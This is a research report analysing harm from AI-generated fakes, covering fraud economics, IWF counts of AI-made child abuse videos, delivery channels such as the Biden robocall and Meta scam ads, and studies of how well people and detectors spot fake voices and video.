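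Scammers would probably still do some screening. In the operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, workers hand promising victims to senior staff, who persuade them to invest. Those staff have limited time, and insiders considered their work too important to automate.

### Cost and marginal uplift

These studies show why the cost of an AI fake is a poor measure of marginal uplift, which also depends on what the attacker could do without AI. In the first invented example, text messages earned $449,500. If hired workers could have written equally good messages for $1 each, the attacker would have earned $399,500 without AI, so the uplift is $50,000. If nobody could have carried out the video impersonations without AI, the uplift from video is the full $75,000, which is more than the uplift from text even though text earns far more.

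Cheap generation has had different effects on different kinds of misuse, perhaps because some already had cheap alternatives to AI. Many political fakes could be made with an actor or an edited clip, and romance scammers could use trafficked workers. AI could still help those workers write fluently in languages they don't speak, but a comparison of labour costs would not include that benefit.

Video also plays a supporting role in romance scams. Most of the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI described brief video calls in which a worker used face-swapping software to convince a victim that the person in the profile was real. A scammer needs few such calls, so they can be worth making even if each is expensive. Cheap writers could not replace these calls, although some operations used a stand-in.

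A person who wants realistic sexual video of a particular child has fewer alternatives that don't involve abusing the child. If the cost of making a fake affects how much it is used, the effect should be especially visible in this case.

### AI-made abuse videos as a test

According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the hotline's analysts identified 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, about 265 times as many. AI-made videos were still only about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos recorded in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*.

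The timing fits the cost explanation. The first AI videos that IWF's analysts saw, in early 2024, put a known victim's face onto existing adult pornography. A fully synthetic one followed soon after, but looked more like a series of photos than a video. In 2025 developers released several open-source video models, which anyone can download and run, and the analysts say offenders took them up immediately. When a model can make realistic video that earlier models could not, a usable fake costs much less to make, whatever the model's price.

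The Japan Times (2025) reports 1,286 AI videos in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2024. That leaves 2,157 for the second half of 2025, only about two-thirds more than in the first. Most of the proportional growth had therefore happened by the middle of the year. A jump this sudden looks more like the effect of tools becoming good enough to use than of a steady fall in price.

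The main rival explanation is that IWF got better at finding the videos. IWF acknowledges that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. But if AI-made videos were as common in 2024 as in 2025, IWF must have missed more than 99% of them in 2024. Between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, the number of webpages on which it found AI material rose fivefold, from 42 to 210, while the number of videos rose more than 600-fold. More searching could explain the extra pages, but it doesn't easily explain why those pages had so many more videos on them.

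More realistic videos also make undercounting more likely. IWF says its analysts often recognise AI material only because they know the victim it depicts, so they may now be counting some AI videos as real footage.

The counts of still images are also useful, because a general increase in searching for AI material should have raised them too.

| Period | AI-made videos | AI-made still images |
| --- | --- | --- |
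| 2024 | 13 | About 7,000 |
| 2025 | 3,443 | 4,586 |
| First half of 2026 | Not in the half-year figures | 6,310 |

Stills fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose. The 2025 figure for stills comes from IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and the 2024 figure is IWF's two-year total of 15,036 images and videos minus the 2025 stills and both years' videos. IWF's analysts believe that some offenders switched from making images to making videos as the tools became easier to get, though IWF doesn't record whether offenders switch. The same pattern could appear if analysts spent more time on sites where people share videos.

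The 2026 figures make a simple switch from images to video less likely. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that IWF found 6,310 AI-made stills in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. If offenders had given up images because video had become easy to make, the number of images should have stayed low. The increase may have occurred because image tools kept improving too, or because IWF searched in different places.

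The video count is strong evidence that cheaper, better tools led to more AI-made abuse material, but it doesn't show how many offenders or victims there were. Raza treats the 260-fold rise as a measure of growing harm. IWF notes that some people make large sets of images of the same child, and if they do the same with video, a few people could account for much of the increase. The fraud formula suggests the same possibility, since nearly all of the extra profit in the invented example came from one attacker making many more attempts.

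## How far does the delivery channel explain harm?

For fraud, the delivery channel probably predicts harm better than the medium does. The channel affects how many people see a fake, who they are, whether anyone can warn them, and whether the scammer can answer their questions. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases and reported losses, because nobody seems to have compared channels and media in a controlled study.

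### Making a fake and delivering it

AI tools make fakes cheaper to make, but they don't provide an audience. A scammer with a flawless video of a celebrity still has to reach people with money to invest.

Advertising prices give an idea of how much this matters. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces Reuters investigations into Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to internal documents from late 2024, Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion high-risk scam ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, or about $1.30 for every thousand times an ad was shown.

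Suppose a scammer spends $1,000 making a fake video and $1,300 per million showings to advertise it. After a million showings, the video accounts for a little less than half of the total cost. After ten million, it accounts for only 7%, so getting the video for free would save the scammer very little.

A channel can also make a poor fake believable. In one case Reuters describes, someone took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and posted a picture of a fake employment badge with her face on it, claiming she was now "crypto currency certified". A former colleague lost C$40,000 because he thought he was dealing with a trusted friend, and at least four others lost money. The scammer needed no cloned voice or video because the messages came from her real account.

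### Four channels compared

| | Phone call | Private message | Paid advertisement | Public post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per person reached | Low for a recording; a live call takes someone's time | Almost nothing to send; more once the person replies | About 1.5 cents in a Reuters test | Free, but most posts reach few people |
| Choice of target | One person or a list of numbers | One person or a group | By age, interests or shopping habits | Little, beyond followers and people who share it |
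| Moderation | Phone companies can check the number but not the words | Weak, especially for encrypted messages | The platform can review an ad before showing it | Mostly after publication |
| Chance of public correction | Low, unless thousands of people get the same call | Low | Moderate, since friends may never see the same ad | Highest |
| Reply in real time | Yes, if the call is live | Yes | No | Only in comments |
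| Media carried | Audio, plus video on a video call | All four | Text, images, and video with sound | All four |

Data on all fraud, with or without AI, suggests that these differences matter. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026). Losses were $1.1 billion each for phone calls and for websites or apps, $639 million for text messages and $569 million for emails.

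Social media scams cause greater total losses than phone scams because they have more victims. By the FTC's count, 28% of reports with a loss began on social media and 11% with a phone call, but the average loss was roughly a third higher for phone calls. Websites and apps accounted for slightly more of these reports (31%) than social media, but their average loss was only about half that of social media. British figures also suggest that scams that start online cost each victim less. About 66% of cases in which scammers tricked someone into making a bank transfer began online, according to Scottish Legal News' *Fraud remains national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3bn*. Those cases caused only a little over 30% of the losses, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. The average loss in the remaining cases, some of which began by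 phone, must have been about four times as high.

The channels scammers use most don't always work best. Phone calls, emails and text messages were the most common forms of contact in 2025 reports to the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation (BBB, 2026). But reports about social media were the most likely to involve a loss, according to Greenwich Free Press' *BBB Report Highlights Riskiest Scams and Growing Fraud Trends*. One likely reason is that people who answer an ad are already interested, while most people who get an unexpected call can hang up.

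These categories only roughly match the four channels. The FTC counts WhatsApp as social media, although people mostly use it for private messages, and its "social media" category combines advertisements with ordinary posts.

### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters got a recorded phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save" their vote for November. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives a detailed account of how this happened. (The FCC is the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies.)

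Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and paid a magician he knew $150 to make the recording. The magician later said that making it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to Nieman Lab.

Kramer put more thought into the delivery. He sent a calling company a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to play the message to people who picked up and to answering machines. He also had the calls display a false number, a practice called spoofing. The number belonged to the household of a former state party chair who was helping to run a campaign for Biden. Kramer explained that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a local number.

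The company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour. Kramer had asked for about 25,000 calls but later said he had targeted 5,000 people, while Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *The AI Election Panic*, puts the number of recipients at up to 20,000. The company's figure is the most reliable because it comes from company records, but some people who were called may not have listened to the message.

Although phone calls are private, a correction came quickly because, with thousands of recipients, someone was bound to notice. At about 6:17 p.m., minutes after the calls were due to start, a confused recipient phoned the former party chair, who had received ten more calls by about 8 p.m. The chair spent that evening and the next day trying to correct the message, and the White House confirmed on Monday that it was fake.

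Kramer may have wanted people to notice. He said he chose the chair partly for their media contacts, and that his calls had led to new rules on AI. But he also asked the magician to delete their emails and stayed silent for weeks. If he wanted publicity, the case is a poor guide to how quickly people would discover a covert campaign.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the calls reduced turnout. A researcher with the calling list could do so by comparing turnout among the people on it with that of similar voters who got no call. The calls couldn't have changed who won, because Biden's margin was much larger than 9,581 votes.

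Investigators traced the calls, although Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. A phone industry group identified Lingo Telecom as the first company to carry many of the calls. Lingo named the company that had sent them, which named the calling company Kramer had hired. The FCC ordered Lingo to stop on February 6, two weeks after the primary. The magician went public on February 23, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

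The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It set the fine at $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the case was so serious. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

### Telephone safeguards

On February 8, 2024, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" apply to AI-generated voices. This made clear that the limits cover software that talks to people live, but it made little difference to cases like Kramer's, because the limits already covered recorded messages like his. The FCC fined him under a separate law against deceptive caller ID, so he could have faced the same fine for hiring a human impersonator. The ruling makes it easier to punish companies and campaigns that use cloned voices without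 permission, but it probably does little to deter a thief who is already committing fraud.

In caller authentication, the phone company that first carries a call digitally signs it to vouch for the caller's right to use the number, and other companies can check the signature. This safeguard depends on the first company knowing its customers. The law firm Cooley (2024) notes that the phone company Lingo labelled Kramer's calls as legitimate even though the number was false. Authentication also can't detect a cloned voice on a call from a number the scammer is entitled to use.

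Lingo agreed to stricter checks as part of its settlement, but the problem went well beyond one company. In 2025 a group of 51 attorneys general wrote to 37 phone companies, alleging that they had broken robocall rules and had not responded properly to requests to trace calls, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025). The letters are evidence of poor compliance, but good evidence on how many scam calls authentication has stopped is hard to find.

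### Celebrity videos in investment advertisements

A fake celebrity video on an unknown account would normally reach few people, but scammers can pay a platform to find an audience. The FTC says ads give them the same targeting tools that real businesses use. Meta's system also tends to show more scam ads to people who have clicked on one, which helps scammers find receptive people.

Simon and Altay argued that AI does little to help political fakes reach voters who might change their minds. The difficulty of reaching receptive people is less of an obstacle to fraud, because a scammer can profit if one viewer in many thousands pays, while a political fake that persuaded so few people would almost never change an election.

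In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested how easy it was to buy this kind of audience. He told advertising agencies that he wanted to run banned ads, and they set up accounts for $30 or less each. His ads, which promised an improbable return of 10% a week, reached more than 20,000 people and drew more than three dozen enquiries. If he spent the roughly $300 he had planned, the ads cost about 1.5 cents per person reached and $8 per enquiry. At that rate, if one enquirer in a hundred invested $10,000, a scammer would spend about $800 on ads for each $10,000 stolen.

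Horwitz's ads showed money raining down on a man at a computer and didn't feature a celebrity. Scammers can evidently attract some victims without deepfakes of famous people, though such deepfakes may attract more.

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It has since called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to give a new one. Neither this figure nor the $7 billion for high-risk scam ads measures harm from deepfakes, because both include other kinds of fraud, such as fake shops.

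*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) deals with deepfakes more directly. On December 3, 2026, the Commission said that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had appeared billions of times in the EU. It preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the use of AI-made impersonations of public figures to promote investments. Meta can still contest the finding.

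Other investigations in 2026 found ads made with AI and ads for AI tools. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) describes AI-made ads for fake gun permits that reached millions of people and often targeted older people and veterans. Mantzarlis's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026) found that many of the ads for apps that make fake nude images came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect. These ads promote the apps, and the apps' users then make the fakes.

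Scammers can also reach users without paying for ads. *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam* (Bell, 2026) traces many fake promotions using the YouTube star MrBeast's name to a large cryptocurrency scam network. Meta estimated that users encountered 22 billion scam attempts a day through unpaid posts, listings and messages, more than through ads.

### From the advertisement to the chat

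Investment scammers usually move people from ads to private conversations, where the scammers can answer questions. In 2025, scammers used AI videos of Abby Joseph Cohen, an investment strategist known for her work at Goldman Sachs, to draw people from Instagram into fraudulent WhatsApp groups, according to Fortune (2025). In another scheme, Facebook and Instagram ads led to WhatsApp groups where people posing as American advisers persuaded victims to buy overpriced shares. The FBI seized $214 million from the second scheme's promoters.

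Moving victims from an ad to a private WhatsApp group also makes it harder for anyone to intervene. Regulators can search Meta's public ad library, but they can't search the group, and its other members may be working for the scammer.

People still do much of the talking in these chats, as they did in the Tbilisi call centre, though the FBI says scammers also use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once.

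### Checks on advertisers

Taiwan has some of the best evidence on advertising safeguards. After a sharp rise in scam ads, it required large platforms to verify the identity of all their advertisers. The government says stricter rules then cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads that impersonate people by 94%. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by at most 29%.

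These results conflict less than they seem to, because Taiwan's figures cover particular kinds of ads over a longer period. During that period, the government also scanned ads with AI, set up a public reporting website and threatened heavy fines. Meta's figure is a better estimate of the effect of verification alone.

Even 29% overstates the worldwide benefit, because when verification blocked an ad in Taiwan, Meta's system showed it more often in other countries. The harm moved with the ads, according to documents quoted in articles that The Pulitzer Prizes reproduced. A rule that works well in one country could therefore leave total harm worldwide almost unchanged.

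Evidence also suggests that platform enforcement works while it lasts. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut the share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, which it says was always meant to be temporary, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Other changes may have contributed, but the rise after the team disbanded strengthens the evidence that enforcement reduced the share.

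Meta also reports that user complaints about scam ads fell by 58% over 18 months. That could mean fewer scams or fewer people bothering to complain. In 2023 Meta staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers' messages. Searches of the ad library can also undercount scam ads, because Meta staff have run the searches they expected regulators to make and removed the scam ads they found.

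### Does channel predict harm better than medium?

The delivery channel probably does explain harm in fraud. Fake news articles and fake videos have both led people to the same kind of investment scheme, and Horwitz's simple ads drew enquiries too. It seems fairly easy for fraudsters to use a different medium for the lure, but much harder for them to do without the private conversation that follows.

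Cases of cloned voices also suggest that the channel matters, though less clearly. A cloned voice in a live call to an executive brought in €220,000, while one in a recording sent to thousands of voters had no measured effect. But the call was meant to get money and the recording to keep people at home, so the difference may have more to do with purpose than with channel. The loss figures have a similar problem, because if investment scammers happen to prefer social media, losses there will be high even if the same scams would work just as well elsewhere. Meta could run a better test by comparing ads for the same scheme with and without a deepfake, but it would need banks' data to see who went on to pay.

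AI-made videos of child sexual abuse are a clear exception. The sharp increase that the IWF found in 2025 came just after better video models became available, and no new delivery channel explains it. Making such a video of a real child is also a serious abuse of that child, even if the maker never sends it to anyone.

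## Which fakes are hardest to check?

In experiments, people usually recognise fake audio slightly better than fake images or text, but somewhat less well than fake video with sound. Scam calls with cloned voices are hard to check mainly because the target has to decide quickly, alone and with little information. Calling the real person back on a known number would expose most of these fakes, however good they sound.

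### Three ways to check

Suppose a man gets a call from someone who sounds like his daughter and says she is in jail and needs bail money. He can listen for artefacts, the traces that AI leaves in its output, consider whether the story is likely to be true, or ring his daughter's own number to confirm who is speaking.

These checks can give different answers. The California candidate with laryngitis used an AI voice to say things he meant. A thief sent the messages from the Canadian recruiter's hijacked Facebook account without cloning a voice. Nearly all experiments test whether people can spot artefacts, which may be the least useful of the three checks against fraud.

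### Political speeches as text, audio and video

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of media, with five experiments and 2,215 recruited participants. In the first experiment, 501 people judged 32 short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fake. The researchers made the fakes by writing scripts, hiring voice actors to read them, and using software to match the politicians' lips to the words. Each speech appeared in a randomly chosen format, such as a transcript, an audio clip or a video. Participants knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one.

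Participants were right about 57% of transcripts, 64% of silent videos, 81% of audio clips and 86% of videos with sound, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. (The paper's discussion gives 82% for video with sound, but its results section gives 85% with subtitles and 86% without.) Participants did better the more they could see and hear, which counts against the view that video is the most deceptive medium. But the low score for text reflects a different task, because a transcript has no voice or face to examine and readers could judge only whether the politician would say such a thing.

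Synthetic voices made the fakes harder to recognise. In an experiment with 302 people, participants identified 83% of deepfake videos of the two presidents when an actor supplied the voice, but 72% when software generated it. Another experiment, with 1,006 people, used only synthetic voices for the fakes, and accuracy on audio was 65%. That experiment also gave participants no feedback and did not tell them how many speeches were fake, so the voices may not explain the whole drop from 81%.

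| Format | Accuracy, fakes voiced by actors | Accuracy, fakes with synthetic voices | Synthetic fakes that raised suspicion unprompted | Real speeches that raised suspicion unprompted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7% | 5% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% | 13% | 9% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 32% | 6% |

The last two columns come from an experiment in which 200 people wrote down whatever came to mind after each speech. They were suspicious of 13% of the fake audio clips, only slightly more than the 9% for real ones. Fake video raised suspicion much more often, but about two-thirds of it still raised none.

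Realistic video can also make a fake voice harder to detect. In another experiment, 206 people tried to tell the politicians' real voices from an actor's. They recognised the actor about 85% of the time from audio alone, but only about 75% of the time when the same audio accompanied genuine footage of the politician. As fake video approaches the quality of real footage, using it could stop being a disadvantage for the attacker.

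### Newer voices and newer video

Groh and colleagues used famous speakers, whose voices most participants already knew. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, instead cloned the voices of 220 ordinary people using ElevenLabs, the service behind the Biden robocall. In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. They judged a clone and the real voice it copied to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener made that judgement only 11% of the time when the clips were of two real people with similar voices. In a second test, 300 other listeners heard single clips and said whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

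A clone can therefore sound like the right person even to someone who might suspect it is synthetic. Listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips, so Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who get a suspicious call ask open-ended questions. The advice is sensible, but they are extrapolating from recordings that averaged about five seconds, and nobody in the study spoke to a clone.

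In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners were even worse at telling cloned voices from real ones. The 50 listeners heard a mix of real voices, clones and invented AI voices, and they called the clones human 70% of the time and the real voices 72%. However, the researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, which made the real voices less natural and may have taken away useful clues.

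*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest of these listening tests, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online game. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Players identified 71% of the fakes, almost the same as the 73% in a similar game in 2021, but accuracy on real speech fell from 73% to 64%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real recordings. They may be right, but at least some of the real recordings came from collections that did not exist in 2021, and these may have been harder to judge. Detection also varied widely between systems. Players caught only 61% of fakes from commercial services, which a scammer could use most easily.

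Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, tested 1,276 people to compare media under conditions closer to a social media feed. Accuracy was 49% for images, 51% for silent video, 54% for audio and 55% for video with sound. Audio was again easier to judge than images or silent video, and slightly harder than video with sound, but these differences hardly matter because accuracy was close to chance for all four.

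People also often fail to recognise videos from recent AI generators as fake. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers labelled videos as real, generated or uncertain. They recognised 69% of the videos from open-source generators, 53% of those from closed ones, and 41% of those from one generator, Seedance 2.0. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists recognised fewer than half of the fake clips.

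| Study | Material | People | Fakes identified | Real items identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Voice clones | 50 | 30% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | AI speech from 138 systems | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |
| Cooke and colleagues | Images, audio and video | 1,276 | 39% | 65% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Generated video of crises | 20 | 60% | 72% |
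| *Reality Perception Gap* | AI-manipulated video | 225 | 45% | 67% |

The average of the last two columns ranges from 51% to 68% across the three voice studies and from 56% to 66% across the two video studies. The video range falls within the voice range, so these results give no reason to think people are worse at recognising fake voices than fake video. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and material, and the crisis videos showed events rather than imitating a particular person.

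*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The audio average comes from only eight results, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 83%. The intervals for all four media include 50%, so the analysis can't establish a ranking.

Participants did much better in a recent study by Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026). *What I See is What I Hear* tested 80 people in person, including 31 with no hearing loss. The hearing participants recognised 90% of the clips in which only the voice was fake, while deaf participants recognised 41%. The clips were videos, so participants could compare the voice with a real face. The result is good evidence that a fake voice is easy to notice in some videos, but little evidence about phone calls,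 where there is no face to compare.

### Why people do better in experiments

Participants in most of these studies knew that some of the material was fake, and judging it was their only task. People in daily life rarely have either advantage. For *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed 1,093 people in Britain sets of five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Some sets contained a high-quality deepfake and others were entirely real. Among people who got no warning, 33% of those who saw the deepfake noticed something odd in their set, compared with 34% of those who saw only real clips.

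A third group was warned that at least one of the five clips was fake, but only 22% chose only the deepfake. Nearly half of the group chose more than one clip, so about 40% of those who chose a single clip must have chosen the right one, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The warning seems to have helped some people find the fake while leading many others to doubt real videos.

Fakes are also much rarer in daily life than in experiments, which makes suspicion less reliable. Lewis and colleagues set out a formula for this. Applied to voices, the chance that a voice is fake when a listener thinks so is

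(d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of voices that are fake, d is the chance that the listener recognises a fake, and f is the chance that they mistake a real voice for one. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, d was about 0.61 and f about 0.33. If half of all voices are fake, as in the experiment, a suspicious listener is right about 65% of the time. If one call in 100 is fake, the same listener is right about 2% of the time. Someone who hung up on every caller who sounded slightly artificial would mostly be hanging up on real people.

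Scammers also try to make their targets hurry. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most listening tests use short, neutral clips, without the urgency, claims of authority and emotional appeals of a real scam call. These tactics probably make people less careful, but the standard tests don't measure how much.

### Automatic detectors

Software often beats people on familiar material. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time. But if it made mistakes equally often on real and fake speech, and one call in 100 was fake, about 85% of its warnings would be false alarms.

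Detectors can also fail badly on material unlike their training data. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a detector rates a fake clip as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 50%. Detectors scored 100% on material like their training data but only 25% on unfamiliar material, where they often mistook real speech for fake. People scored about 74% to 76%. CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* describes a detector trained on celebrities' faces that worked much less well on other people. This is a serious weakness because so many victims are private individuals.

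Video detectors also perform poorly on current fakes. On the same measure, seven specialised detectors in *Reality Perception Gap* scored between 49% and 69%. When set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of real videos, the best of the seven caught 14% of the fakes.

Phone calls add another difficulty. A traditional phone line carries only a narrow band of frequencies, roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, and mobile networks compress speech further. This probably removes some of the traces that detectors rely on, especially detectors trained only on clean recordings. Most forensic tools also need a finished recording, as Barrington and colleagues note, but the target of a scam needs a warning during the call. Listening to everyone's calls to provide one would raise privacy problems.

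### What fact-checkers find hard

Fact-checkers more often say audio is the hardest medium to check. The human rights group WITNESS ran a response force of about 40 experts who analysed suspicious clips for journalists. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network, four of the six high-impact cases the force investigated in depth were audio. Shirin Anlen, who managed the project, said fake audio seemed the easiest kind to make and the hardest to detect. Analysts often need to know how the speaker normally talks, and music, background noise or overlapping voices can hide signs of manipulation.

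Six cases are too few to show how common audio fakes are or how hard they are to check, especially since WITNESS chose which cases to investigate. Anlen also said that experts were less prepared for audio than for video, so some of the difficulty may come from a shortage of good tools. That would fit the emphasis on faces in detection research.

Fact-checkers in West Africa describe the same problem. During Ghana's 2024 election, staff at the fact-checking organisation Dubawa tried several detection tools on viral recordings, got inconsistent results, and then compared the recordings with the politicians' earlier interviews. One colleague had dropped some audio claims during Nigeria's 2023 election because she could not verify them. A researcher at a Nigerian think tank said that studying someone's speech closely enough to check a recording can take a week, and sometimes months.

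Video gives fact-checkers more evidence than audio, which has no faces, clothes or buildings to match with other footage. When a deepfake appeared to show a top Ukrainian general denouncing President Zelensky, the fact-checkers at StopFake found the genuine video, from the previous year, that someone had altered to make it, so they could show the public exactly what had changed. This advantage is probably shrinking, because a fully generated video has no original to find.

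A leaked recording of a politician is also hard to check because fact-checkers can't rely on the politician's denial. Politicians deny genuine recordings too. The man whose daughter seems to be calling from jail can check more easily by calling her own phone. If she answers it at home, he knows the call from jail was fake.

### Checking through a second channel

A victim can check a request and still be fooled, as happened in the fake meeting in Hong Kong that cost the British engineering firm Arup about $26 million. In January 2024 an employee received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. According to Hong Kong police, the employee suspected phishing but was reassured by a video call in which the financial officer and several colleagues looked and sounded genuine. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered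 the fraud only after contacting head office.

The fakes were less capable than they seemed. Police said the thieves had prepared the video in advance from public footage. The people on screen gave instructions, and the meeting ended abruptly without any real conversation, so one unexpected question might have exposed them.

An executive at Ferrari asked such a question in July 2024. Bloomberg reported that the executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but sent from an unfamiliar number. A caller then imitated Vigna's voice and southern Italian accent well, but the executive noticed something slightly mechanical about the voice and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up, and Ferrari lost nothing.

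Both employees became suspicious, but suspicion alone was not enough to stop the Arup fraud. The Arup employee looked for reassurance in a meeting that the thieves had arranged, which added video but no independent evidence. The Ferrari executive asked for something that the thieves could not have learned from recordings of Vigna's voice. The Arup employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office afterwards, and would have prevented it by doing so before sending the money.

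An invented example shows how much an independent check can matter. Suppose a nearly perfect fake convinces 95% of employees, but 90% of those employees call back on a known number before they pay. If every call reaches the real person and stops the payment, the fraud succeeds 9.5% of the time. At a firm where nobody calls back, a crude fake that convinces only 60% of employees succeeds 60% of the time.

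In practice, simple checks would miss some fakes. A scammer can supply a false number to call, and a reply to a hijacked account goes to the thief. Answers to personal questions may be on social media, and a real relative in trouble might not answer the phone. Companies also have little reason to announce that a routine call back stopped a fraud, so nobody knows how often the method works. Two well-known cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show that a simple check can expose a convincing fake voice and that a firm with poor checks can be fooled even by video that can't answer questions.

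### Is audio harder to check?

The claim that audio is hardest to check holds for some recordings and calls, but not for audio in general. Artefacts in a voice seem about as easy to notice as those in other media. Participants in Groh and colleagues' experiments were worse at judging audio than video with sound, especially when they had no reason to be suspicious. But those fakes predate the video generators that now fool people about half the time. The claim is stronger for leaked recordings, because fact-checkers have few clues to follow and often no trustworthy person to ask.

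The claim that fake voices are hardest to check is plausible for short, private and urgent calls, but it rests mostly on individual cases. Listeners are worse at detecting fakes in shorter clips, and on a private call nobody else can notice a mistake. But the difficulty comes largely from the pressure to act before checking, which scammers can also apply in a text message or a video meeting. A better test would simulate scams in different media, vary how long people have to respond, and record how many try to contact the person being impersonated.

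## Do emotion and vividness explain which fakes do harm?

Vividness probably explains only a little. In experiments, video is sometimes more believable than text and changes people's opinions slightly more, but a text conversation with an AI system can also be very persuasive. Emotion explains more, though not in a simple way. Victims report losing far less money to frightening phone calls than to slow investment scams. Fake sexual images can harm the person they show even if nobody believes they are real.

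### Is seeing more persuasive than reading?

Many forecasters assumed that people are moved most by what they see and hear. Danielle Citron called video and audio "visceral" in 2019. The assumption is still common. Loth and colleagues, whose experts rated video the most threatening medium, say the rating fits earlier work suggesting that more lifelike media are more persuasive.

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested the idea directly in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. In autumn 2020, 5,724 Americans looked at an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about one candidate, Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack ad or nothing extra (Washington University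 in St. Louis, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*).

The scandal deceived 42% of those who saw the video, 44% of those who heard the audio and 42% of those who read the text. The video made people feel slightly worse about Warren than the other versions did, but the difference was not statistically significant, nor was the video significantly more damaging than the attack ad. If the six groups were about the same size, the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be about 4 percentage points, so video could have had a small advantage but not a large one.

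In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) used real footage instead of deepfakes. Their two experiments tested 48 political ads and 24 popular videos about COVID-19 on 7,609 Americans. For each clip, participants either watched the video, read a detailed transcript or got no new information.

Those who watched were more likely than those who read to believe the events had really happened, by 0.26 to 0.28 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move an average reader above about 61% of readers. Watching also changed attitudes more than reading did, but only by 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move an average reader above about 54%.

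Video's advantage over text is small in absolute terms, but the transcripts also had little effect (0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations compared with no information), so watching a clip changed attitudes roughly twice as much as reading its transcript. A transcript is probably less engaging than a well-written article, so the experiments may exaggerate video's advantage.

The two projects produced different results on belief. Wittenberg and colleagues found an advantage for video that would equal roughly 13 percentage points in the Warren experiment, but video had no advantage there. Flaws in the 2020 deepfakes may have cancelled out video's usual advantage. If so, the advantage could return as fakes improve.

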